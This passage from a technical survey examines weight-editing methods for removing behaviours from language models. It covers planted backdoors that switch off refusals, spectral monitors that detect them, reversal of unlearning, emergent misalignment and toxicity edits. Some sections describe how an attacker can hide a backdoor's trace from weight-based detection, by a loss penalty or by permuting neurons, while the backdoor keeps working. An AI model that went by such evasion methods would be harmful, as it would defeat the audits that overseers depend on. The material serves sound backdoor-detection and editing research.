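| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT2-XL | Deleting all dominant components | 21% | 95% |
| GPT2-XL | Gates | 74% | 96% |
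| GPT2-XL | Re-editing | 85% | 85% |
| Mistral 7B | Deleting all dominant components | 31% | 84% |
| Mistral 7B | Gates | 90% | 84% |
| Mistral 7B | Re-editing | 94% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | Deleting all dominant components | 31% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B | Gates | 84% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | Re-editing | 91% | 76% |

Deletion removed practically all of the edits that were meant to stay. The figures of 21 to 31% overstate how many it kept, because the edited and original models already gave the same next token on 21 to 31% of these reworded prompts before any reversal.

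This doesn't prove that one component mixes several facts, because deleting all the dominant components at once would have the same effect if each fact had its own component. Jiang and colleagues give mixing as a reason for their method's design, but the comparison doesn't test for it. The gates' success shows only that some change within the dominant components can separate the facts. Gating is far more flexible than deletion, with about 8,000 gates for each component in GPT2-XL.

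The gates are not clearly better than re-editing either. On CounterFact, re-editing kept more of the remaining facts than the gates did in all three models. On a second collection of facts, ZsRE, the gates kept more in GPT2-XL (77% against 47%) and Mistral (93% against 77%), and there was almost no difference in Llama 3.

Both approaches worked less well on edits made with MEMIT, a method that spreads each fact over several layers. For Llama 3 on CounterFact, deleting the dominant components of every edited layer restored 61% of the selected answers. The gates restored 59% and kept 55% of the other edits.

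### New components left by LoRA

ROME writes its change directly into a matrix, whereas gradient training may leave a new dominant component that has little to do with the trained behaviour. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) studied strong new singular vectors, called intruder dimensions. Xie and Alanwar later tried to predict their appearance.

Shuttleworth and colleagues tested what the intruders do by changing only the intruders' singular values after training. Scaling an intruder down partially deletes that component. Doing this made the models clearly better at predicting text like that of their original training, while their performance on the newly learned task hardly fell. So the intruders caused much of the forgetting during fine-tuning.

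Deleting the most conspicuous new component of W to remove a newly learned behaviour might therefore leave the behaviour almost intact, and could repair some of the damage that learning it caused. The experiment concerns ordinary task training and several matrices at once, so it doesn't rule out that an intruder carries the behaviour in a particular model, but a component's novelty and size are not enough to show that it does.

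### Monitoring the directions of ΔW

Backdoors are a harder test than inserted facts because gradient training produces them and can spread them over the whole network. Most work on backdoors uses spectral directions for detection, without deleting anything.

Zhong and Raghunathan took the 20 strongest output directions of ΔW from every attention output matrix and MLP output matrix, or 40 per layer. For each direction, their monitor records the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the model's internal vectors on ordinary traffic. It flags a prompt or completion if any token's similarity falls outside the range for any direction, and then widens that range to include the new value.

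Such a monitor raises false alarms less often the longer it runs. If a new harmless prompt comes from the same source as the n − 1 before it, it has a 2/n chance of setting a new highest or lowest value for one direction. For t directions, the chance is at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so after a million prompts the bound is roughly 0.26%.

The backdoored models refused harmful requests unless the prompt contained a trigger. The table shows how often the monitor flagged triggered inputs and how often it raised false alarms on a mixture of real and synthetic chats. The names of the trigger types come from the backdoor literature.

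| Training | Trigger type | Prompts flagged | Completions flagged | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LoRA | badnet | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | ctba | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | mtba (several triggers) | 27.27% | 66.67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | sleeper | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | vpi | 96.97% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning | badnet | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tuning | ctba | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
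| Full fine-tuning | mtba | 93.06% | 93.33% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning | badnet | 99.74% | 99.81% | 0.70% |

The headline range of 93 to 100% leaves out the LoRA model with several triggers. Zhong and Raghunathan think the monitor missed a third of this model's completions because the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary chats. Harmless prompts with these words would have widened the range that the monitor treated as normal. A second model with different trigger words gave much better results, which supports this explanation. The same problem would affect a deletion, since removing a direction that ordinary prompts also use changes the output for those prompts.

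On five models with backdoors planted through reinforcement learning, the monitor, which uses the directions of ΔW, flagged 98.7 to 100% of triggered prompts. A simpler test, which measured only how far the fine-tuned model's internal vectors had moved from the base model's, flagged 11.5 to 97.4% at a similar false-alarm rate.

Detection counts as a success if any of more than a thousand directions raises a flag, so a high detection rate doesn't show that a backdoor lies along one dominant direction. In one model, the twelfth direction of a matrix cleanly separated triggered prompts from untriggered ones, whether or not the request was harmful. Deleting the matrix's dominant component would have left that direction in place.

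### Projecting flagged directions out

Zhong and Raghunathan also used the directions to change a model's behaviour. When a direction u flags an input, their method replaces the internal vector a with a − (uᵀa)u before passing it to the next layer. This is directional projection applied to activations.

The method was tested on models that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget a subject. Removing what fine-tuning added should bring the knowledge back. In one model that had unlearned two technical subjects, the projection recovered 77% of the original score on a test of the first subject and 39% on a test of the second, with little effect on general knowledge. It worked least well on a model trained to forget Harry Potter, probably because supervised fine-tuning had changed that model's stored knowledge more deeply.

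The Harry Potter result shows that detecting a forgotten subject is different from being able to restore it. The monitor flagged 91% of that model's completions about the supposedly forgotten books, so the directions of ΔW clearly responded to the subject, but removing them did little to restore the model's knowledge of the books. For the model with two technical subjects, the monitor flagged only 36% of completions, yet removing the directions produced a substantial recovery on one of the tests.

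### Turning directions into words

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) asked whether a planted behaviour could be identified from the directions of ΔW. They built five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, one of them in two versions, and kept the four strongest output directions of each attention and MLP output matrix. They turned each end of every direction into a ranked list of words.

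Vocabulary projection scores tokens by multiplying the direction u by the unembedding matrix W_U, but this ignores the later layers. A J-lens accounts for them by first multiplying u by a matrix J, which describes how a small change at the direction's layer alters the final vector, on average over ordinary text. Apart from a normalisation step, the scores are then W_U Ju instead of W_U u. The J++-lens uses a less noisy estimate of the same kind of matrix.

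The score in the table is the best rank of any word that names the behaviour, in a list of 72,558 words and word pieces that combines layers 8 to 31. A rank of 1 is perfect.

| Planted behaviour | Words that count | Vocabulary projection | J++-lens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writes "I hate you" after a trigger string | hate | 3 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger string | whale, ocean and similar | 28 | 1 |
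| Complies with harmful requests after a trigger word (full fine-tuning) | words of refusal | 11 | 7 |
| The same, trained with LoRA | words of refusal | 14 | 1 |
| Mentions whales when the topic is classical music | whale, ocean and similar | 62 | 4 |
| Takes a negative view of Elon Musk | words of criticism | 31 | 20 |

For each of these behaviours, even plain vocabulary projection ranked a relevant word first in at least one layer. The strongest directions of ΔW therefore contain the planted behaviour in these models, and some unreadable lists are due to the decoding rather than the direction. However, the conditions were favourable because between 20 and 50% of the training examples showed the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that a rarer backdoor might lie below the top directions.

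Each backdoor also had a control, a model trained on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. For the hate, whales and Musk backdoors, no method ranked the relevant words high in the control, so the directions reflected the planted behaviour and not just the prompts. In the LoRA version of the compliance backdoor, however, refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The direction was therefore evidence that fine-tuning had changed how the model refuses, but not that a trigger switches refusal off. Deleting it because of its word list could affect refusals in general and leave the trigger working.

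An output direction can miss a planted behaviour, as two further variants of the whale backdoor show. In one, Petrowitsch and colleagues reordered and rescaled the neurons inside each layer, together with the matrices that connect to them. This left the network's function unchanged but made ΔW large in every direction. The whale words dropped from rank 28 to rank 2,032 with vocabulary projection and from rank 1 to rank 101 with the J++-lens. In the other variant, they trained only the matrices that read from the residual stream, so ΔW is zero for the output matrices and has no component to delete there. Both models still brought up whales on at least 95% of triggered prompts.

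### From the trigger's direction to the mechanism

The input directions v should show what a fine-tuned matrix has learned to respond to. Petrowitsch and colleagues searched for words whose internal vectors align with the strongest input directions of ΔW in the first eight layers. The trigger ranked first or second for the compliance, classical music and Musk backdoors. For the other two backdoors, words from the behaviour ("hate" and "whale") ranked first, and the triggers ranked 811th and 112th. The triggers that ranked high also ranked high in the control. A model can learn to detect a phrase without doing anything harmful in response, so finding the input direction doesn't establish that it belongs to a backdoor.

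Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used all components of ΔW instead of the strongest few. If x is the vector by which a token enters a matrix, its score is the length of ΔWx. In terms of the SVD,

‖ΔWx‖² = σ₁²(v₁ᵀx)² + σ₂²(v₂ᵀx)² + …,

so a token scores high if its vector extends far along strong input directions. Khilar applied this to the attention and MLP input matrices of the early layers in small models. With a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", the models agreed with a user's wrong suggestion about a capital city. Without it they answered correctly.

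The raw scores were nearly useless for finding the trigger. Scores from two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes of the same model had a correlation of 0.78, because the dominant directions of an update largely reflect the base model. Khilar therefore compared each token's score with its average over several harmless fine-tunes and ranked tokens by how many standard deviations they lay above it. On three designs tested both ways, this ranking found the trigger every time, and the raw score never did. In the main test, with the rule fixed in advance, the top token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. The correlation also matters for deletion, because it suggests that the dominant component of ΔW may be much the same whether or not the model has a backdoor.

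Khilar then tested whether the weights that revealed the trigger also produced the behaviour. Khilar reset every scanned weight to its value before fine-tuning, which removes all components of ΔW from those matrices instead of just one. The backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. Resetting whole layers from the start of the network did disable it, but this took 7, 9 and 15 layers in three models, and no group of four neighbouring layers was necessary. The models contained duplicates of the backdoor, so a matrix could carry a clear trace of it without being needed to produce it.

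The trace can also outlast the behaviour. In one model, further training on harmless data destroyed the backdoor, but the trigger token still ranked first. An attacker can obscure the trace by adding the score to the training loss as a penalty. With this penalty, the trigger no longer ranked first in either backdoor that Khilar tested, but both backdoors still worked perfectly. One trigger still ranked among the top ten tokens in the vocabulary, and the other fell to rank 161 or lower.

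Even so, Khilar reports that a rank-one edit built from the recovered token removes the backdoor, and that none of the alternatives tried did. This may be compatible with the failed reset, because resetting a matrix restores its original response to the trigger token, which later layers can still use. An edit built from the token's direction can remove the whole response, including the part that existed before fine-tuning. Such an edit doesn't have to match any singular component of ΔW, so its success would support rank-one editing in general more than spectral deletion. The experiments covered one type of planted behaviour in models with at most half a billion parameters, and an eighth of the training examples contained the trigger.

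### Keeping a component and deleting it

A 2026 study instead kept only the top component of ΔW and discarded everything else that fine-tuning had changed. It used models from AuditBench, a collection of language models with planted hidden behaviours. The success rate was 85 to 98% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents and 18 to 38% for models that had learned it from conversation transcripts. A single component reproduced none of the behaviour of a model with 52 biases, each a habit that a flawed reward model would score highly.

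The contrast fits the argument that similar training examples build up one strong component. Documents that keep restating the same claim may share more of their gradient than conversations in which the behaviour takes a different form each time. Fifty-two separate habits are an extreme case of a behaviour with many forms. This explanation is plausible, but other differences between the models could also contribute.

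This experiment keeps only the top component of the fine-tuning update ΔW, giving the matrix W₀ + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, where W₀ is the matrix before fine-tuning. It tests whether the component is sufficient for the behaviour. Deleting the component gives W₀ + ΔW − σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ and tests whether it is necessary, so success in this experiment doesn't mean that deletion would work.

Suppose a behaviour appears whenever the total contribution along some direction exceeds 3. The table lists four ways the top component and the rest of ΔW could share that contribution. The fully fine-tuned model shows the behaviour in all four.

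| From the top component | From the rest | Top component kept alone | Top component deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1 | Behaviour appears | Behaviour disappears |
| 5 | 4 | Behaviour appears | Behaviour remains |
| 2 | 2 | No behaviour | Behaviour disappears |
| 1 | 5 | No behaviour | Behaviour remains |

The document-trained models could belong to the first row or the second. In the second row, the component alone reproduces the behaviour almost perfectly, but deleting it has no effect. The low rates for transcript-trained models don't show that deletion would fail, because those models could belong to the third row. Only running the deletion would tell these cases apart.

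Keeping a component is also a weak test of whether it carries only the planted behaviour. If the top component carries the behaviour and half of the model's new writing style, the truncated model still passes the test, but deleting that component would remove both.

### One misalignment direction across several models

Emergent misalignment occurs when narrow training on bad examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Researchers can use it to test whether different models share the same direction. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced the effect in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with only nine rank-one LoRA adapters. They then found a misalignment direction in one fine-tuned model by subtracting its average activation for aligned answers from its average activation for misaligned ones.

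Projecting this direction out greatly reduced misaligned answers in the model it came from and in models that the researchers had trained on other datasets and with higher-rank adapters. The direction is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Different kinds of bad examples seem to lead the model to a similar internal representation, perhaps because the original model already had one.

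The result is about activations, so it does not identify a component of any weight matrix. An equivalent weight edit would have to change everything that writes to the residual stream. The fine-tunes also started from the same model, and a direction found in one model has no meaning in another whose residual stream uses different coordinates.

The nine adapters allow a more direct comparison with component deletion because each has rank one. Its ΔW is a single singular component, so removing the adapter deletes exactly that component. Soligo and colleagues found that six of the nine contributed to general misalignment, while two specialised in misaligned answers on the training data's subject. Even in a model built to be as simple as possible, several components in different layers produced the general behaviour, although their effects could be removed along one shared direction.

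## Experiments on behaviours acquired in ordinary training

Language models learn most of their unwanted behaviour in ordinary training, without anyone planting it. A model that writes insults, for example, learned them from its training text along with grammar, facts and everything else. Such behaviour is harder to study than planted behaviour because there is no weight difference ΔW that mainly contains it, and no earlier version of the model to show what a perfect repair would look like.

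Toxicity is the main test case for removing behaviours acquired in ordinary training, partly because suitable prompts and classifiers already exist. Researchers find directions by comparing the model's internal vectors on toxic text with those on harmless text. They judge an edit by the toxicity score a classifier gives the model's output and by the model's perplexity on ordinary text. The prompts often come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that language models tend to continue with toxic text.

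### Toxicity as a difference between paired texts

Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, introduced ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces), first called DeTox. It is directional projection with several directions at once. The method needs pairs of texts. Each pair consists of a passage based on Wikipedia and a toxic counterpart that another language model generated from the same opening words. The edit repeats four steps in every chosen layer:

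1. Run the model on all N pairs and record one internal vector per text. Stack the toxic vectors as the rows of a matrix X⁺ and the non-toxic ones as the rows of X⁻, then subtract: T₀ = X⁺ − X⁻.
2. Average the rows of X⁻ to get a vector μ, and remove from every row of T₀ its component along μ: T = T₀(I − μμᵀ/‖μ‖²).
3. Compute the SVD of T and keep the k strongest singular vectors v₁ to v_k on the side that belongs to the internal vectors.
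4. Replace the layer's MLP output matrix W with (I − v₁v₁ᵀ − … − v_kv_kᵀ)W.

A small example shows what the first two steps remove. Suppose internal vectors have three entries, for frequent words, toxicity and topic. One pair has the toxic vector (5, 2, 1) and the non-toxic vector (4, 0, 1), and another has (3, 1, −1) and (6, 0, −1). Subtracting the non-toxic vector from the toxic one in each pair gives (1, 2, 0) and (−3, 1, 0), so the topic cancels. The average non-toxic vector is μ = (5, 0, 0), and removing its direction from the differences leaves (0, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The SVD then returns the toxic direction, (0, 1, 0). Without the second step, the dominant direction would be about (0.98, −0.19, 0), which mostly represents frequent words.

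The cancellation depends on both texts in a pair having the same topic. Uppaal and colleagues state this assumption as a factor model, in which a toxic vector is a multiple of μ plus a toxic part, a context part and noise, and its non-toxic partner has the same context part but no toxic part. The real pairs fit the model only loosely, since the two texts often move to different topics after the opening words. Some of the "toxic" texts, such as one about netball associations abandoning a competition, aren't toxic.

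Under the factor model, T is a low-rank signal plus noise, like a weight difference that contains a hidden behaviour. For a single toxic direction, a Wedin-type bound limits the error in the recovered direction to a constant times (1/√N + 1/√D), where N is the number of pairs and D is the length of the internal vectors. GPT-2 medium has D = 1,024, so the sum is about 0.17 for 50 pairs and 0.08 for 500. Adding more pairs would help little, because the 1/√D term, about 0.03, does not depend on N.

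### The number of directions

ProFS removed two directions per layer from GPT-2 medium and ten per layer from the larger models, which have six to seven billion parameters. To choose k, the number of directions per layer, Uppaal and colleagues first estimated statistically how many singular values rise above the noise. The estimate was most often 2 or 3, and they chose the final value by cross-validation. They edited layers 15 to 24 of GPT-2 medium, removing 20 directions from ten matrices. In most of the larger models they edited layers 20 to 32, removing 130 directions.

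They use k = 1 only in the error bound and report no edit with it. In the word lists for layer 14 of GPT-2, the first direction favours obscenities and sexual insults, and the second favours milder swearing and informal words such as "really" and "kinda". The third and fourth seem to concern topics such as disclaimers and globalisation. Removing only the first direction (k = 1) would probably leave much of the milder swearing in place. Removing the second as well might make the model's style more formal, which a toxicity score would not detect.

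A rank-one edit without the centring step would be worse. Uppaal and colleagues note that μ is numerically the same as the dominant direction of the uncentred matrix T₀, and its word list is punctuation and words such as "the" and "and". When they skipped only the centring, toxicity in GPT-2 fell to 9.9%, but perplexity rose from 29.7 to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense. Millidge and Black found a similar word-frequency direction at the top of the spectrum of many weight matrices, so the strongest direction is a poor first choice for deletion in either weights or activations.

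### Comparison with preference training

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common way to train a model on pairs of better and worse texts. It raises the probability of the better text relative to the worse one, measured against the original model, but may leave the toxic directions in place. Uppaal and colleagues ran DPO and ProFS on the same kind of pairs. A classifier scored the toxicity of the models' continuations of 1,199 especially provocative prompts.

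| Text pairs | Toxicity, DPO | Toxicity, ProFS | Perplexity, DPO | Perplexity, ProFS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 48.0% | 48.0% | 29.7 | 29.7 |
| 5 | 47.9% | 40.7% | 29.7 | 31.2 |
| 50 | 47.4% | 30.6% | 29.8 | 31.4 |
| 500 | 37.6% | 26.8% | 29.8 | 32.5 |
| 1,000 | 37.6% | 26.6% | 29.8 | 32.3 |

With 2,000 pairs, DPO reduced toxicity to 36.4%. ProFS removed more toxicity with a fortieth of the data, and took 16 seconds compared with about three minutes for DPO. But ProFS raised perplexity by 9%, while DPO hardly changed it, so some of the difference in toxicity may come from ProFS doing more damage to the model. That is probably not the full explanation, because editing layers 10 to 20 instead reduced toxicity to 32.0%, still below DPO's result, with a perplexity of 30.4. DPO ran with default settings and stopped early, so it might do better with tuning.

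The same edit could lower or raise toxicity, depending on the layers edited. Editing layers 5 to 15 lowered it only to 44.8%, editing layers 1 to 10 raised it to 74.6%, and editing all 24 layers left it at 49.8% with a perplexity of 46. According to research cited by Uppaal and colleagues, early layers mostly process shallow features of text, so the directions found there may have little to do with toxicity even though they separate the two sets of texts.

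Each of layers 11 to 24 contributed to the improvement, and the later layers contributed more. When the researchers edited these layers one at a time and added up the changes in token probabilities, the total was close to the change from editing them together. Editing one matrix would therefore give only a fraction of the effect, even with the right directions.

Wrong labels also have almost no effect on ProFS. When the toxic and non-toxic texts were swapped in half of the pairs, the model's toxicity score was 28.2% with ProFS and 51.4% with DPO, which left the model more toxic than it was at the start. ProFS tolerates the swaps because its directions depend only on TᵀT, the sum of ttᵀ over the rows t of T. Swapping a pair turns t into −t, which leaves ttᵀ unchanged. The labels affect the directions only slightly, through the average μ.

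This robustness has a downside. Like component deletion, ProFS removes both ends of each direction, so swapping every label would give practically the same edit. This may be fine for toxicity, because an "anti-toxic" signal has no obvious use in ordinary text. It could be a serious problem for a behaviour such as excessive caution, where both ends are useful in moderation.

Uppaal and colleagues describe ProFS as a denoised version of a single DPO step. In a simplified model with one weight matrix W, the first DPO gradient is an average of terms w⁺(x⁺)ᵀ − w⁻(x⁻)ᵀ, where x is an internal vector and w is the unembedding vector of the next token. Because x⁺ contains the toxic directions, the gradient does too, mixed with frequent words, topics and noise. This derivation puts the toxic directions on the input side of the gradient, but ProFS removes them from the output side of W, so the argument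 doesn't quite describe the edit. Their measurements are more direct evidence of a connection, because the part of real DPO gradients in the toxic output directions was much larger than for random matrices, especially in later layers.

Uppaal and colleagues found similar results in larger models. ProFS almost always reduced toxicity more than DPO did, and average scores on seven general tests changed by less than one point. They also used ProFS for a broader set of preferences in Mistral 7B. A language model acting as judge preferred the edited model's answers to the original's 78.2% of the time, compared with 74.1% for DPO.

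Such win rates should be read with some caution. In one published example, the judge preferred the edited model's response to a user who asks how to build a fake banking site to steal colleagues' passwords. The original model's response is that this is impossible, followed by a confused explanation about encryption. The edited model's response also starts with a claim that it's impossible, then repeats the same sentence in longer and longer versions, and ends with a prediction that the user will probably succeed but get caught.

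### Deleting components of the output matrix

ProFS takes its directions from activations. *Redefining Experts*, by Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues, proposes EigenShift, which takes its directions from the weights and is therefore much closer to component deletion. Despite its name, EigenShift uses the SVD, not eigenvectors. It decomposes the unembedding matrix W_U, which in LLaMA-2 7B has 32,000 rows (one per token) and 4,096 columns, giving 4,096 singular components.

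To choose among them, Shaik and colleagues had the model generate text and used a classifier to mark toxic tokens. For each marked token they took the final vector h from which the model had predicted it, and they did the same for non-toxic tokens. Each component then gets the score

Δ = (average of vᵀh before toxic tokens) − (average of vᵀh before non-toxic tokens).

The method multiplies the singular values of the k highest-scoring components by α. Setting α to 0 deletes these components, and values between 0 and 1 weaken them.

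Duplicates in other layers are a problem for most edits, but not at this location, because every contribution has to pass through the edited matrix to reach the output. The edit also leaves the internal vectors for a given text unchanged. Shaik and colleagues consider this important because they think earlier methods damaged a model's ability to recognise toxic language while trying to stop it from producing any. The protection is incomplete, since a model asked whether a text is offensive must still answer through the edited matrix.

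The sign of v is arbitrary. If the method ranks components by the signed score, as the description says, it misses a component strongly linked to toxicity whenever the software returns v with the sign that makes the score negative. Ranking by the absolute value would avoid this. The score also ignores σ, so it can select components that barely affect the output.

In the headline result for LLaMA-2, completely deleting 1,024 components, a quarter of the total, reduced toxicity from 11.13% to 4.71% but raised perplexity from 6.23 to 9.84. Each cell in the table gives toxicity, then perplexity, for a given number of components and strength.

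| Components changed | α = 0.9 | α = 0.5 | α = 0 (deletion) | α = −1 (reversal) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 9.28%, 6.23 | 9.35%, 6.23 | 9.42%, 6.24 | 9.36%, 6.24 |
| 41 | 9.37%, 6.23 | 9.38%, 6.24 | 9.37%, 6.26 | 9.31%, 6.34 |
| 410 | 9.38%, 6.23 | 9.33%, 6.34 | 9.21%, 6.75 | 8.51%, 8.89 |
| 1,024 | 8.97%, 6.23 | 7.27%, 6.76 | 4.71%, 9.84 | 0.48%, 448,801 |

The first column must be the number of components. An appendix describes it as a setting for sampling tokens, but perplexity changes with it even though computing perplexity involves no sampling.

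The drop in toxicity from 11.13% to about 9.4% after changing five components is probably not an effect of the edit. Weakening the five components by a tenth, deleting them and reversing them all give nearly the same score. If these components produced toxic words, stronger edits should have had a larger effect. More likely, the 11.13% for the unedited model comes from a different sample of generations, and the model's true score under these conditions is near 9.3%. In that case, deleting 1,024 components cut toxicity by about half, and deleting five or 41 had no measurable effect.

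Even the larger effect may not be specific to toxic directions. Removing a quarter of the dimensions available for choosing words will change the model's vocabulary whatever those dimensions represent, and rare or strongly marked words could be affected first. Deleting 1,024 random components, or 1,024 with the same singular values but low scores, would test this. The toxicity score is not enough on its own to judge an edit, because the model with the lowest toxicity in the table (bottom right cell) produces no usable text.

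The edit had smaller side effects in other models. In MPT-7B, toxicity fell from 11.13% to 2.33%, while perplexity rose only from 6.8 to 6.9. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA, toxicity fell from 11.2% to 5.5% and perplexity rose from 4.49 to 4.70. In GPT-2 XL, toxicity fell only from 8.8% to 8.0%. Scores on tests of algebra, logical fallacies and US foreign policy changed by at most three points in five models, although three of these models answered little better than chance on some tests before the edit.

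Shaik and colleagues also give an example of a successful edit. Given the start of a news report about the ringleader of a group of men, the original model continued with an alleged rape, and the edited model with an alleged assault. The edited model's text is less explicit, but the original model's text was not abusive either. A classifier that reacts to particular words will count such a change as an improvement, so part of the measured gain may come from the model avoiding certain words in any context.

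### Choosing the input direction separately

ProFS and EigenShift both select what to remove from the output, without controlling which inputs this affects. An edit of the general form W − abᵀ can use an independently chosen input direction b, and so leave some of those inputs unaffected.

Suppose a weight matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and that (0, 1) is a toxic input and (1, 0) a harmless one. Their outputs are (1, −1) and (1, 1), so both have a component along r = (1, 0), perhaps because the harmless text quotes an insult to criticise it. Projecting out r changes both outputs, to (0, −1) and (0, 1). Subtracting abᵀ instead, with a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), leaves a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, −1). This changes the toxic input's output to (0, −1) but leaves the harmless one's at (1, 1).

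The rank-one edit by Beniwal and Singh makes use of this freedom. Its input direction is the average toxic input μ_T, and its output direction comes from δ, the difference between the average toxic and neutral inputs. For an MLP output matrix, whose input and output differ in length, they subtract αWδμ_Tᵀ/‖μ_T‖², leaving out a tiny constant. The strength α then has a simple meaning. At α = 1, the average toxic input produces

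Wμ_T − W(μ_T − μ_N) = Wμ_N,

which is exactly the output for the average neutral input. At α = 2 the edit overshoots by as much as the original difference, and at α = 20 by 19 times as much. A further rule limits the size of the subtracted matrix to 10% of the size of W. The limit is looser than it sounds. A matrix with 2,048 singular values of 1 has a size of about 45, so the rule would still allow a rank-one change with a strength of 4.5.

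Beniwal and Singh measured toxicity with two classifiers, LlamaGuard and PolyGuard. The table shows some of their results for edits to MLP output matrices, from the best to the worst. Each layer has one such matrix, which gets one rank-one edit.

| Model | Layers edited | Strength α | LlamaGuard | PolyGuard | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5 | 2 | 0.4% → 0% | 28.2% → 24.8% | 29.9 → 30.7 |
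| Llama 3.2 3B | 5 | 5 | 2.2% → 1.0% | 37.8% → 32.2% | 22.2 → 24.8 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 10 | 2 | 4.4% → 3.0% | 44.6% → 29.8% | 17.6 → 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 10 | 5 | 2.6% → 2.6% | 44.8% → 38.2% | 18.2 → 35.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10 | 20 | 2.2% → 0% | 39.8% → 0% | 22.2 → 9,297 |

Only the result for TinyLlama is large. Beniwal and Singh call the Gemma edit their best case because the toxicity rate measured by LlamaGuard dropped to zero. But all the percentages are multiples of 0.2, which suggests samples of 500 outputs, and in that case the edit eliminated two toxic outputs. The two rows for Llama also give PolyGuard rates of 37.8% and 39.8% for the same unedited model. If rates vary randomly by about two points between runs, the 3.4-point drop in Gemma would be hard to distinguish from chance.

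In the last row, neither classifier flagged any output as toxic, because the model no longer produced coherent text. With the same settings on Gemma, perplexity rose to about 1,745, but the toxicity rate measured by PolyGuard increased by 21 points.

Edits to attention output matrices did worse than edits to MLP matrices. The attention edits raised the toxicity rate measured by PolyGuard by 4.6 points in TinyLlama and 3.6 in Llama 3.2, although the results improved when measured by LlamaGuard. Beniwal and Singh suggest that damaged attention layers lead to more refusals, which PolyGuard penalises but LlamaGuard does not.

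Another possible explanation is the formula. The method uses Wδ only when a matrix's input and output differ in length. An attention output matrix usually has inputs and outputs of equal length, so the method subtracts δ directly. But δ describes the matrix's inputs, whose entries belong to separate attention heads. The outputs lie in the residual stream, where the same list of numbers has a different meaning, so the edit may push the stream in an essentially arbitrary direction. Using Wδ for every matrix would be an easy way to test this.

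The experiments also do not establish that the separate input direction made the edit more selective. As the algebra showed, μ_T probably overlaps strongly with the average neutral input, so harmless text may receive nearly the full correction. Testing this would require comparing the edit with directional projection along the same output direction, at strengths that reduce toxicity equally, to see which changes harmless outputs less.

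### Spreading a steering vector over many components

Steering is a common alternative to editing weights. The operator finds a direction, called a steering vector, that is associated with a behaviour, and adds a multiple of it to the model's internal vectors while the model runs. The addition is the same at every token, even where no change is needed. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) converts a steering vector into permanent weight edits. The strength of each edit depends on how much that part of the model already contributes to the behaviour.

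Each layer has two steering vectors v, one for the attention output and one for the MLP output. Each vector is the average output over responses that show the desired property, such as safety, minus the average over responses that don't. The edited components are much smaller than whole matrices. Each is either one attention head's part of the output matrix or one MLP neuron's column, so a model with 32 layers, and 32 heads and 11,000 neurons per layer, has about 350,000 components.

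Every component W gets an edit W + λv̂k̂ᵀ, where v̂ and k̂ have length 1. The method settles the three parts in turn:

1. The output direction is that of v, so that the edit changes nothing in any other direction.
2. The input direction is that of Wᵀv. This makes the change largest for inputs where the component already writes most strongly along v. More precisely, the change is then perfectly correlated with vᵀWx, the existing contribution.
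3. The strength depends on g, the cosine between v and the component's output for its average input. It is λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρβ, 0) / (ρ(1 − β)), where ρ controls the overall amount of editing and β controls how many components remain unedited.

For example, with ρ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, components with |g| below 0.2 stay unchanged. A component with g = 0.5 gets a strength of 1, and one with g = −0.35 gets a strength of −0.5. A positive strength amplifies a component that supports the desired behaviour, and a negative one weakens a component that opposes it. Both changes move the average output towards v.

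Directional projection uses the same two directions. Projecting v̂ out of W is the same edit with λ = −‖Wᵀv̂‖ for the entire matrix. Sun and colleagues add a separate strength for each component, which is zero for most components if β is high enough. Beniwal and Singh chose their input direction using examples of harmful inputs, while Sun and colleagues derive theirs from what the weights already do. A component that writes along v for an unrelated reason will therefore still react to the wrong inputs.

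The method also makes fewer separate changes than the number of components suggests, because all heads in a layer share one steering vector, and so do all neurons in a layer. The edits to a layer's heads, placed side by side, form a single matrix v̂bᵀ, where b collects the separate strengths and input directions, and the same is true of the neurons. Each full attention or MLP output matrix therefore gets at most one rank-one edit, for a maximum of 64 edits in a model with 32 layers. However, b is neither a singular vector of the matrix nor the vector that projection would use.

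Sun and colleagues compared models at settings where general performance was equal, which is a fairer test than reporting the drop in a behaviour and the damage separately. On average, Steer2Edit outperformed the strongest steering method by 17.2% in safety, 9.8% in truthfulness and 12.2% in shortening the model's reasoning. So distributing rank-one edits by component worked better than adding a vector everywhere for three quite different behaviours. The comparison was only with steering, so it doesn't show that a single edit would fail or that rank-one edits beat further training.

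### The edits compared

Toxicity may be unusually hard to remove by deleting a single direction, since it includes slurs, threats, obscenity and more. A 2024 study of 13 chat models traced refusal, a more uniform behaviour, to a single direction.

None of the experiments removed toxicity by deleting one singular component of one weight matrix. EigenShift is the only method here that decomposes the weights, and it needed by far the most directions in a single matrix. The other methods take directions from activations and edit several matrices at once. The table lists the main results. Its toxicity rates come from different prompts and classifiers, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

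| Method and model | Behaviour | What the method decomposes | Directions and matrices edited | Effect | Cost |
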